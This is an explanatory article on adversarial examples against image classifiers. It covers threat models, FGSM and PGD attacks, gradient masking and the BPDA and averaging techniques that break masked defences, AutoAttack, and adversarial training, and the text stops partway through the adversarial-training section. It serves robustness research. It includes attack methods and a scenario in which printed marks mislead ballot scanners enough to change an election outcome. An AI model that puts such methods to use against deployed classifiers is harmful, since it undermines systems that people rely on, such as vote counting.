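# Adversarial training for image classifiers, and why data augmentation does not replace it

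## Image classifiers, data augmentation and adversarial examples

Adversarial training is a method of training machine-learning models, most often image classifiers, on inputs that an algorithm has altered to make the model get them wrong. Researchers developed it to address a weakness they described in neural networks in 2013. A change to an image's pixels too small for a person to notice can turn a correct classification into a wrong one. Data augmentation, an older and almost universal practice, also trains a network on altered images, but the alterations are random. It does not replace adversarial training, because in experiments it leaves most of the weakness in place.

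### Pixels, scores and two gradients

A computer represents a colour image as a list of numbers, three per pixel (red, green and blue), which researchers usually scale to between 0 and 1. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, has images of 32 by 32 pixels, so each image is a vector x of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. ImageNet, a larger standard collection, has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. At the common input size of 224 by 224 pixels, each ImageNet image has 150,528 numbers. Image files generally use 8 bits for each number, which allows 256 levels, so one step between levels is 1/255 of the full range.

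A classifier is a function f that takes such a vector and returns one score for each class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. In a neural network, f depends on adjustable numbers called weights, written θ, of which there are often many millions. Training means finding weights that give a low loss J(θ, x, y), which measures how badly the network's scores fit the correct label y. The usual loss, cross-entropy, converts the scores into probabilities and then takes the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. The loss is about 0.01 when that probability is 99% and about 4.6 when it is 1%.

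Training lowers the average loss over many images in small steps. At each step the training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, meaning how fast the loss would change if each weight changed a little, and moves the weights the opposite way:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \, \nabla_\theta J(\theta, x, y)$$

where α is a small step size. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes this gradient, can just as cheaply compute a different one: the gradient with respect to the pixels, $\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)$, with the weights held fixed. This is the input gradient. For a small change δ to the image, the loss changes by roughly the dot product of δ and the input gradient, so the sign of each entry indicates whether brightening or darkening that pixel value would make the network's answer worse. Ordinary training has no use for the input gradient. It moves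 the weights and leaves the image alone, whereas an attack moves the image and leaves the weights alone.

### What data augmentation is for

A network with millions of weights can fit its training photographs very closely and still do poorly on new ones. Data augmentation counters this by changing the photographs at random, in ways that leave the label true, each time they come up in training. A cat shifted three pixels to the left is still a cat. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe the usual choice as transformations, such as translations, that one expects to meet in the test set. The common ones are:

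- Crops and flips: cut a random window out of the image, and mirror it left to right half of the time.
- Colour changes: shift brightness, contrast, saturation or hue by random amounts.
- Cutout: blank out a random square, so that the network cannot depend on one part of the object.
- Mixup: blend two images pixel by pixel in a random proportion, and blend their labels in the same proportion.
- CutMix: paste a rectangle from one image into another, and divide the label according to area.
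- AutoAugment: search beforehand for the set of transformations, and their strengths, that gives the best accuracy on held-out images.
- AugMix: run one image through several random chains of transformations, average the results, and penalise the network if its predictions differ between versions of the same image.

Mixup and CutMix only loosely fit the idea of a label-preserving change, because they change the label along with the image. AutoAugment comes closest to using a network to choose the changes, but its search ends before the final training begins. None of the seven methods uses the input gradient of the network being trained to decide how to change a particular image.

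### The discovery of adversarial examples

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues published *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a trained network classified correctly and used a numerical optimiser (L-BFGS, with pixel values kept within their legal range) to search for a very small change that would make the network mislabel them. The search reliably succeeded. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, people could not tell the altered images from the originals on some datasets, including ImageNet. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) credits the idea to both Szegedy's group and Battista Biggio and colleagues, who published the same kind of attack that year.

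Goodfellow and colleagues later changed the classification of an image by GoogLeNet, a strong ImageNet network of the time, with a perturbation only as large as the smallest bit in an 8-bit image. Cameras routinely discard finer differences when they save 8-bit images.

Szegedy's group also found that many of the altered images fooled other networks, including networks with a different number of layers and networks trained on a different set of photographs. This is called transfer. It is evidence that the errors are not just accidents of a single training run. It also means that someone who cannot inspect a classifier can train a substitute, compute adversarial examples on it, and try them on the target. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) lists transfer between different learning techniques, for instance from support vector machines (an older kind of classifier) to neural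 networks, and between tasks, for instance from labelling regions of an image to detecting objects in it. Some perturbations are also universal, meaning that a single pattern misleads models on many different images (*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, 2025).

Adversarial examples transfer better between some networks than others, though. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) tested transfer across a large collection of networks. Examples computed on ordinary networks fooled other ordinary networks and networks trained for robustness, but examples computed on the robust networks transferred poorly to the ordinary ones.

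### An exact definition, and the threat model

Let x be an image with true label y, and let Δ be the set of changes that an attacker may make. In the definition that Croce and colleagues use, a change δ succeeds if

$$\delta \in \Delta \quad \text{and} \quad \arg\max_c f(x+\delta)_c \neq y$$

and x + δ is then an adversarial example. Researchers choose Δ so that every allowed version of the image still has y as its true label. A lot hangs on this condition. Without it, replacing the cat with a photograph of a dog would count as an attack, and a network that correctly answered "dog" would have failed.

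Definitions vary slightly. Many papers also require that the network classified the original image correctly, while some count any change in the prediction, even if the original prediction was wrong. An attack can be untargeted, meaning that any wrong class counts as success, or targeted, meaning that the network must predict a particular class the attacker chose in advance.

A threat model states what a given test assumes about the attacker, which Carlini and colleagues divide into goals, capabilities and knowledge. They argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false. An attacker with no limits could defeat the classifier by flipping bits in the network's weights or painting over the picture.

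For images, the attacker's capabilities are usually defined by a norm, which measures the size of the perturbation δ as a single number, and a budget ε, which is the largest value that number may take. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The standard budgets on CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, and the standard ℓ∞ budget on ImageNet is 4/255.

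With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, an attacker can change a pixel value stored as 120 to anywhere from 112 to 128, and can change all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image independently and at once. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the attacker could move one value by half its range or spread the change evenly over the whole image, moving each value by about 2.3 steps. Moving every value by the full 8 steps has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, so each budget allows some changes that the other doesn't.

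These budgets are conventions, and they have been criticised for different reasons. Carlini and colleagues call norm-bounded threat models highly limited and a poor match for real attackers. They still consider passing the test necessary, though far from sufficient, because a network that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is unrealistically strong, since simple detectors pick out the altered images almost perfectly, and that results on tiny CIFAR-10 images generalise badly to higher resolutions. The point about detectors matters to someone who plans to deploy one, but it is weaker as a criticism of the test, which measures whether the classifier labels the image correctly. An attacker who knows about the detector can also try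 to evade it. The point about resolution is a good reason to want ImageNet results alongside the CIFAR-10 ones.

The last part of the threat model is what the attacker knows. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes four levels of access: white-box (full access to the model and its defences), grey-box, black-box and no-box (no knowledge and no direct access). A white-box attacker can compute input gradients directly, while a black-box attacker may have to rely on queries or on transfer from a substitute network. Most evaluations assume white-box access because it permits the strongest attacks. Carlini and colleagues also justify this assumption with Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule from cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. Robustness to a white-box attacker also implies robustness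 to a black-box attacker with the same budget, but not the reverse.

### Corruptions, odd photographs and stickers

Networks also fail on other kinds of difficult image, and a remedy for one kind may not help with another. Of these failures, those on common corruptions are the closest to data augmentation. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test set made by applying 15 types of corruption to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity each. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather such as snow and fog, and digital effects such as JPEG compression. They are often plainly visible and are not tailored to the network being tested. The score is an average over corruption types and severities, whereas an adversarial test searches for the worst change in the allowed set.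 "Robustness" in a paper's title can refer to either kind, and Hendrycks and Dietterich note that many authors use the word on its own to mean only adversarial robustness.

Unusual natural photographs are also a separate case. A classifier may fail on a chair lying upside down or a cow on a beach, which are scenes unlike most of the training data. These photographs are not altered versions of other images, so the perturbation budget ε does not apply.

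An attacker who puts a printed sticker on a road sign may well have used the network's gradients to design its pattern. But the sticker is visible, and it can change the pixels it covers by any amount, far more than an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows. Such patches need their own threat model, and Croce and colleagues list them among possible later additions to their benchmark.

### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

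Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every change in the allowed set Δ. Because Δ includes making no change, robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. Computing robust accuracy exactly requires determining whether any allowed change to each test image causes an error, which is intractable in general, so researchers run attacks and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might have caused more errors. Researchers commonly use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

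High clean accuracy is weak evidence of high robust accuracy, partly because a test set is a random sample of ordinary images. Random sampling is bad at finding rare failures, whereas an attacker searches for them deliberately. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault.

Croce and colleagues' RobustBench leaderboard shows how far apart the two numbers can be. The networks below are from its April 2026 CIFAR-10 list for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. All of them are WideResNets, a family of convolutional networks whose names include two numbers, one for depth and one for width.

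| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| WideResNet-34-10, Jacobian adversarially regularized | 93.79% | 0.26% |
| WideResNet-28-10, bilateral adversarial training | 92.80% | 29.35% |
| WideResNet-28-10, robust training with 10 million synthetic images | 93.69% | 63.89% |
| WideResNet-94-16, adversarial training with 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

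Clean accuracy varies by about two percentage points across these networks, and robust accuracy varies by almost 74. The network in the second row was trained with a published defence that shaped its input gradients, and it is slightly more accurate on clean images than the network in the last row. Anyone choosing between the two by clean accuracy would pick the second-row network, which fails on nearly every attacked image.

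Most robust networks lose more clean accuracy than the ones in the table. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports average accuracies of 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust across all 98 robust models that RobustBench listed for this budget. The 30 ImageNet models, at 4/255, averaged 73.12% clean and 46.69% robust.

On ImageNet, too, clean accuracy does not reliably predict accuracy under attack, even among networks built to be robust. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested several such networks on 1,000 validation images with a perturbation size of 4/255. Two networks with 75.3% clean accuracy scored 38.8% and 47.0% under AutoAttack, and a third with 75.0% clean accuracy scored 53.6%.

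Training on much larger and more varied collections of images has not removed the problem either. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on about 400 million captioned images from the internet, can classify photographs in categories it had no specific training for. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports that under AutoAttack, plain CLIP scored 0.00% on ImageNet and averaged 2.69% over fifteen datasets, while the best robustly trained model in the comparison averaged 43.85%.

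## FGSM, PGD and the measurement of robustness

Robust accuracy depends on the attack as well as the network, because a weaker attack leaves more images correctly classified. Most attacks on image classifiers build on two algorithms. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single large step, and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones.

### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed FGSM as a quick alternative to the L-BFGS search with which Szegedy's group had found its adversarial examples. The attacker wants the change δ that raises the loss the most while moving no pixel value by more than ε. Solving this exactly is hard, because the loss of a deep network is a very complicated function of the image. FGSM therefore replaces the loss with a linear approximation around the original image:

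$$J(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx J(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i, \qquad g = \nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on δ, so only the sum matters. Each δᵢ appears in just one term of the sum and has its own limits, −ε and ε, so the attacker can choose each one separately. Where gᵢ is positive the best choice is ε, and where gᵢ is negative it is −ε. Either way the term comes to ε|gᵢ|. The best perturbation, and the increase in loss that it should produce, are

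$$\delta = \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i| = \varepsilon \, \|g\|_1$$

where ‖g‖₁, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the entries.

For an image of only three pixel values, with loss gradient (0.2, −0.5, 0.1) and a budget of ε = 0.03, FGSM adds (0.03, −0.03, 0.03), and the predicted increase in loss is 0.03 × (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.024. Moving along the gradient itself, scaled so that its largest entry just reaches the budget, would add (0.012, −0.03, 0.006). The predicted increase would then be only 0.018, because most of the allowance for the first and third values is unused. Moving along the gradient gives the largest predicted increase under an ℓ2 budget, where all the pixel values share one allowance.

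Real images have far more than three values, which makes the attack much stronger. If the n entries of the gradient have an average absolute size of m, the predicted increase in the loss is εmn, which grows with the number of pixel values even though no single value moves any further. For a CIFAR-10 image and a budget of 8/255, an average absolute size of 0.03 would give a predicted increase of about 2.9. That would lower the probability of the correct class from 99% to between 5% and 6%.

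Goodfellow and colleagues tried FGSM on MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with a budget of ε = 0.25. This budget is large, but the pixels in these images are close to either ink or no ink, and people can still read the altered digits. A maxout network, a type popular at the time, misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

FGSM finds the worst case for some simple models. Logistic regression separates two classes with a single weighted sum of the pixels, and the loss rises as that sum moves toward the wrong class, so the perturbation that raises the loss most is exactly ε times the sign of the gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell 3s from 7s, and its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% on FGSM images.

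In deep networks the approximation gets worse as the budget grows, because the linear formula leaves out the curvature of the loss. Doubling ε doubles the linear term but quadruples the curvature term, so the gradient at the original image eventually stops being a good guide to the loss at the edge of the allowed set. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found that as they allowed larger perturbations, the successful ones resembled the gradient less, and some pointed partly against it.

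A network trained against FGSM can fail completely against a stronger attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports on WideResNets trained against FGSM on CIFAR-10. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, they had 61.58% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. With a budget of 8/255, they had 84.89% clean accuracy but 0.00% robust accuracy.

### Projected gradient descent

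PGD recomputes the gradient as it goes, so it can follow the loss as it bends. For an ℓ∞ budget the procedure is:

1. Start from a random point in the allowed set, by adding a random amount between −ε and ε to every pixel value.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current point, and move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Project back into the allowed set: if a value is now more than ε away from its original, return it to the limit.
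4. Clip every value to the range from 0 to 1, so that the result is still a valid image.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Restart from other random points, and count the attack as successful if any of the runs produces a misclassification.

In symbols, steps 2 to 4 are

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

where Π stands for the projection and the clipping.

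With a budget of 8/255, a pixel that starts at 120 must stay between 112 and 128. If PGD's random start puts it at 125, the step size is 2 and the gradient is positive twice in a row, the value goes to 127 and then to 129, and the projection returns it to 128. If the gradient then changes sign because other pixels have moved, the value can come back down to 126. FGSM cannot make that correction. For a pixel that starts at 3, the budget alone would allow values from −5 to 11, but clipping keeps it between 0 and 11. For an ℓ2 budget, PGD steps along the gradient instead of its sign and, if the total change is longer than ε, shrinks it to length ε.

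Most of PGD existed before 2017. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier attack by Alexey Kurakin and colleagues, the basic iterative method, which repeated small FGSM steps and clipped the result. Mądry and colleagues added starts from many random points and made a much stronger claim for the method.

PGD requires more computation than FGSM. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, ran PGD with 20 steps of size ε/4 and three restarts, which takes about 60 gradient computations per image, compared with one for FGSM.

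### The restart study

Because PGD tries to move uphill on the loss, it can get stuck on a low peak when a much higher one is nearby. If the loss had many peaks of very different heights, PGD's result would depend heavily on its starting point and would be hard to trust. To test this, Mądry and colleagues took five images from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 evaluation sets, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each one, and let every run continue until the loss stopped rising. They did this for ordinarily trained networks and for networks trained against PGD.

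For each image and network, the final losses were closely grouped, with no outliers. But the runs ended at different points, about as far apart as one would expect of random points in the allowed set, and the loss dipped along the straight line between end points. So there were many separate peaks of nearly the same height, and it made little difference which one PGD reached. The peaks were much lower on the networks trained against PGD.

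From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that PGD is close to the strongest possible first-order attack, one that uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input. If so, a network that resists PGD should resist every other first-order attack. They noted that isolated higher peaks in the loss could still exist, but they had not found any in 100,000 restarts and argued that other gradient methods would struggle to find them too. They compared this to cryptography, where a cipher only needs to resist attackers with realistic computing power.

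The study is good evidence that restarts make little difference on the networks tested, but it has two limitations that turned out to matter. It is much weaker evidence about other networks, since it covers only a few images and models, and a defence can change the shape of the loss. It also measures only the height of the cross-entropy loss, while an attacker cares whether the prediction changes.

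### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Suppose PGD causes errors on 400 of 1,000 test images. Anyone can confirm those errors by feeding the altered images to the network. PGD failed on the other 600, but it may have missed an allowed change that would cause an error. The robust accuracy is therefore at most 60%.

A high robustness score may come from a robust network or from a badly implemented attack, and readers cannot tell which from the score alone. Papernot and colleagues gave this ambiguity as a reason for releasing CleverHans, a library of standard attack implementations. Croce and colleagues note that for the usual norm budgets, calculating robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Certified methods prove that some images are safe, which gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, but this bound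 is often far below the true value.

Evaluators can tighten the upper bound on robust accuracy by running several attacks and counting an image as safe only if it survives all of them. If two attacks each break 50 out of 100 images, and 40 of those are the same, together they break 60. The combined estimate of robust accuracy is 40%, compared with 50% from either attack alone.

### Gradient masking

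The bound can be very loose under gradient masking, where the network's gradients no longer lead an attack to errors that still exist. For example, the loss may be flat around an image and then rise steeply a short distance away. The gradient at the image is zero, so PGD stays where it is and finds no error, while an attacker with another way of finding the steep region still succeeds.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, investigated how common this was. They examined nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness to white-box attacks without a mathematical proof, and attacked each defence under its own paper's threat model. They found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for a form of masking that follows from the design of the defence. Their attacks defeated six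 of the seven completely and the seventh partly.

They found three causes and developed a countermeasure for each:

- Shattered gradients arise when the defence includes an operation with no useful derivative, such as JPEG compression or rounding. If the operation returns an image close to the one it received, the attacker can run it normally on the forward pass and pretend on the backward pass that it changed nothing. Athalye and colleagues call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough over many steps.
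- Stochastic gradients arise when the defence makes random choices at test time, so that a gradient computed for one choice is wrong for the next. The attacker draws many random choices and averages their gradients, a technique called Expectation over Transformation.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when the defence feeds an image through a network again and again, which makes the whole computation extremely deep. The attacker can rewrite the problem in terms of other variables, or use BPDA to skip the loop.

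These are some of the results, for the defences where the original accuracy under attack is available for comparison:

| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy in the original evaluation | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (each pixel value becomes a row of ones and zeros) | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
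| Image transformations, strongest version | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend (a generative model cleans up the image first) | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The defenses in the third and fourth rows used image transformations including cropping, rescaling and random resizing, which are also standard forms of data augmentation. The defenders applied them at test time, hoping that the attacker could not prepare for every random choice. The paper on random resizing and padding had dismissed an attack over a larger set of random choices as computationally impossible, but averaging the gradients made it work.

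The other two of the nine defences used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not push their accuracy below what the original papers had reported. One was Mądry and colleagues' network, with an accuracy of 47% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training lowered the accuracy to 30% at the same ε.

Athalye and colleagues also list five signs of masking that an evaluator can check for:

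- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images. (It should always succeed, since it could replace the whole picture.)
- Random sampling, with 100,000 points or more, finds errors in the allowed set where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget does not lead to more errors.

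They caution that these checks may not catch every case. For defences that use randomness, Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing the random choice and attacking again. If the attack still fails, randomness cannot be the reason, and the attack is probably broken.

### AutoAttack

By 2020, evaluators had good advice, but many applied it badly. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) wanted a test that needed no expert tuning. They traced many of PGD's failures to two of its components.

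One weakness of PGD is its fixed step size. The result depends heavily on the chosen value, and the loss usually stops rising after a few steps, so running PGD for longer does not necessarily make it stronger. Auto-PGD (APGD), a proposed replacement, starts with a step of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed range, and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps have raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step and continues from the best point so far.

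The other is the cross-entropy loss, which barely changes with the image when the network is very confident. If a network gives three classes scores of 10, 6 and 2, and the first is correct, the correct class has a probability of about 98%. Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change their order for any image, so the network's predictions and robustness stay the same. But the probabilities of the two wrong classes become e⁻⁴⁰⁰ or less, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then also zero, so PGD can't use it to decide how to change the image.

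Croce and Hein's alternative is the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where a logit is a class score before its conversion into a probability:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{z_{\text{wrong}} - z_{\text{correct}}}{z_{\text{1st}} - z_{\text{3rd}}}$$

The numerator is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class, and the denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall. The ratio is positive only when the network is wrong. In the example it is (6 − 10)/(10 − 2) = −0.5, and multiplying the scores by 100 does not change it.

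AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, and each one only has to deal with the images that have survived so far:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps.
- APGD with a targeted version of the DLR loss, which tries to push the image into each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, again with nine target classes.
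- Square Attack, a black-box attack that tries random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries and no gradients at all.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. In all but one case, the robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in 8. The exception differed by 0.03 points and had originally been evaluated using a PGD variant with 180 restarts, which takes far more computation.

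The next table compares the four attacks on five of the CIFAR-10 networks. The budget was 8/255, except for the last network, where it was 0.031.

| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% | 58.6% |
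| Jacobian adversarially regularized | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| Pang and colleagues, 2020 | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Xiao and colleagues, 2020 | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

The most extreme case is the network by Pang and colleagues, which has a clean accuracy of 93.52%. APGD found almost no errors on it with the cross-entropy loss, but found an error on every image with the DLR loss. FAB also found an error on every image, but it did not lower the accuracy of the network by Xiao and colleagues at all from its clean value of 79.28%. The best single attack on that network was the one that uses no gradients. For bilateral adversarial training, combining the attacks lowered accuracy almost two points further than the best single attack did.

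Mądry and colleagues' conjecture has held up well on their own network, where years of stronger attacks have lowered the measured accuracy by only about three points, but it has not held up in general. Croce and Hein compared attacks on 43 networks built to resist ℓ∞ perturbations. The best of their standard PGD settings, with cross-entropy loss, left an average accuracy of 54.84%. Replacing the loss with DLR lowered this to 50.47%, and replacing PGD with APGD, which also uses only gradients, lowered it further to 48.53%. Most of the drop came from changing the loss, which the restart study had kept fixed.

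### RobustBench as a test procedure

A standard attack helps only if people use it in the same way. RobustBench, the leaderboard whose results appear in the previous section, was built to give every network the same test. Its maintainers run AutoAttack themselves rather than rely on numbers from a defence's creators. Each entry needs a public paper and a copy of the trained weights. If someone later finds a stronger attack on a listed network, the leaderboard shows the resulting lower accuracy in a separate column. In 2026 Bunzel used 186 robust networks from four of its lists.

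Croce and colleagues also exclude three types of classifier:

- Classifiers whose input gradients are generally zero.
- Classifiers that make random choices when they process an image.
- Classifiers that run an optimisation loop for each image.

The exclusions match the three causes of obfuscated gradients fairly closely, but an excluded defence may still work. Croce and colleagues accept that randomness can help to improve robustness and to prove it, but they know of no standard attack that reliably tests randomised defences. A randomised defence's absence from the leaderboard is therefore no evidence against it.

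AutoAttack can overestimate robustness even for networks that satisfy the rules. It reduced the robust accuracy of the network by Xiao and colleagues from a reported 52.4% to 18.50%, but Square Attack had done better than the white-box attacks, which is a sign of masking. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack again with 30 restarts, the accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack now warns users whenever Square Attack lowers the result by more than 0.2 points after the white-box attacks have finished. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, to which researchers should add attacks designed for the specific defence.

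### Where PGD still misleads

The masking that Athalye and colleagues found came from defences, but PGD can also be unreliable on a network that has none. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) report such a case in *Busting the Paper Ballot*. They trained undefended classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot paper, using greyscale images of 40 by 50 pixels. The task is easy, and the networks got more than 99.9% of clear cases right.

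Mahmood and colleagues then ran 20 steps of PGD with ε = 0.031 on 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles. On a ResNet-20, a common convolutional network, the gradient at the first step was exactly zero for all 1,000 images. On a smaller convolutional network, it was zero for all 500 filled bubbles. The gradients vanished because the networks were so confident that the computer rounded their probabilities to exactly 1 and 0, a problem Croce and Hein had described. Accuracy also stayed above zero with no limit on the perturbation, which is another of the warning signs of gradient masking. The standard DLR loss needs a third-highest score, so it doesn't work on this two-class task, but a version modified for two classes overcame the masking. As far as Mahmood and colleagues know, all earlier examples of gradient masking came from attempts at defence.

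High confidence on an easy task can be enough to make PGD fail, so a network given ordinary or augmented training can appear robust when it is not.

Mahmood and colleagues also show that a high robust accuracy may not be high enough. They consider a two-candidate race with a two-point margin, in which 12% of ballots are left blank. An attacker prints faint marks in the trailing candidate's bubbles, and the machine misreads 10% of them as votes, which is a robust accuracy of 90%. Some blank ballots become votes for the trailing candidate, and some votes for the leader become invalid because the machine detects two marks. If 30% of voters resubmit such a ballot without correcting it, the trailing candidate wins by about half a point.

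Some recent defences repeat the older pattern. *Keep It Real* (2025) examines defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One, based on the Hyperprior compression model, held up well against attacks that used gradients computed through the compressor, but its accuracy collapsed under black-box attacks and BPDA. Compressors that produce more realistic images lost only a little accuracy under the same attacks. Against one of these, attacks using the true gradients were the most effective or nearly so, which suggests that gradient masking did not fully explain its robustness. At the larger budget of 16/255, though, an approximate gradient sometimes worked better than the true one.

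PGD can also overstate the robustness of networks trained against attacks. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports that a network trained with a modified form of FGSM scored 51.31% under 50 steps of PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack. That gap of nearly nine points is larger than many of the improvements reported for new defences. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) found that two earlier defences, MART and UIAT, lost accuracy sharply as the number of attack steps rose from 10 to 500. The paper proposes a competing defence, so an independent check would be welcome, but a test with only 10 steps is a poor basis for comparison.

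Researchers have looked for ways to detect failed attacks automatically. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a check that flagged 11 of 12 set-ups with known gradient masking. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 64% to 100%. Durgule recorded the whole path of PGD on 3,000 images per model to see whether the path indicates how robust a network is. Networks with quite different robust accuracies had similar loss curves, and their gradients changed direction by similar amounts from step to step. The number of steps before the first wrong prediction distinguished the networks better. The experiment used small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, so the result may not carry over to larger models. It does suggest that a normal-looking loss curve is not enough to validate a PGD result.

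Even results labelled "AutoAttack" are not always comparable. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40, which gives accuracies about 0.5 points higher than those on RobustBench. Comparisons between networks within the paper are still fair because all of them face the same attack, but comparing them with the leaderboard would slightly overstate their robustness.

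*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) departs further from the standard test, using a milder attack because AutoAttack is almost useless for ranking networks without adversarial robustness. AutoAttack reduces nearly all of them to an accuracy below 10%. Two of the training set-ups the paper compares seemed to improve robustness under the milder attack but made no difference under AutoAttack, although the differences were not statistically significant. A milder attack can show that one fragile network is slightly less fragile than another, but not that either would withstand a stronger attack.

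## Adversarial training

PGD can find images that a trained network misclassifies. Adversarial training runs an attack like PGD on the network at every training step, then trains the network on the resulting images.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights with a low average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues kept the average but replaced each image's loss with the largest loss that an attacker could cause within the allowed set Δ:

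$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\delta_i\in\Delta} J(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

where N is the number of training images. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem and the outer minimisation is training. Problems of this form are much older than deep learning. The statistician Abraham Wald studied them in the 1930s and 1940s.

The objective does not depend on any particular attack. If the inner maximum for an image is below 0.69, the network gives the correct class a probability above 50% on every allowed version of that image, so no allowed change can cause an error. Finding the maximum is the hard part. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, point out that it is inside the average, so the training program has to solve a separate maximization problem for every image.

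Logistic regression is one case with an exact solution, because FGSM finds the worst perturbation. With labels y of +1 or −1 and a score of w·x + b, the ordinary loss and the worst-case loss are

$$\log\left(1+e^{-y(w\cdot x+b)}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \log\left(1+e^{-y(w\cdot x+b)\,+\,\varepsilon\|w\|_1}\right)$$

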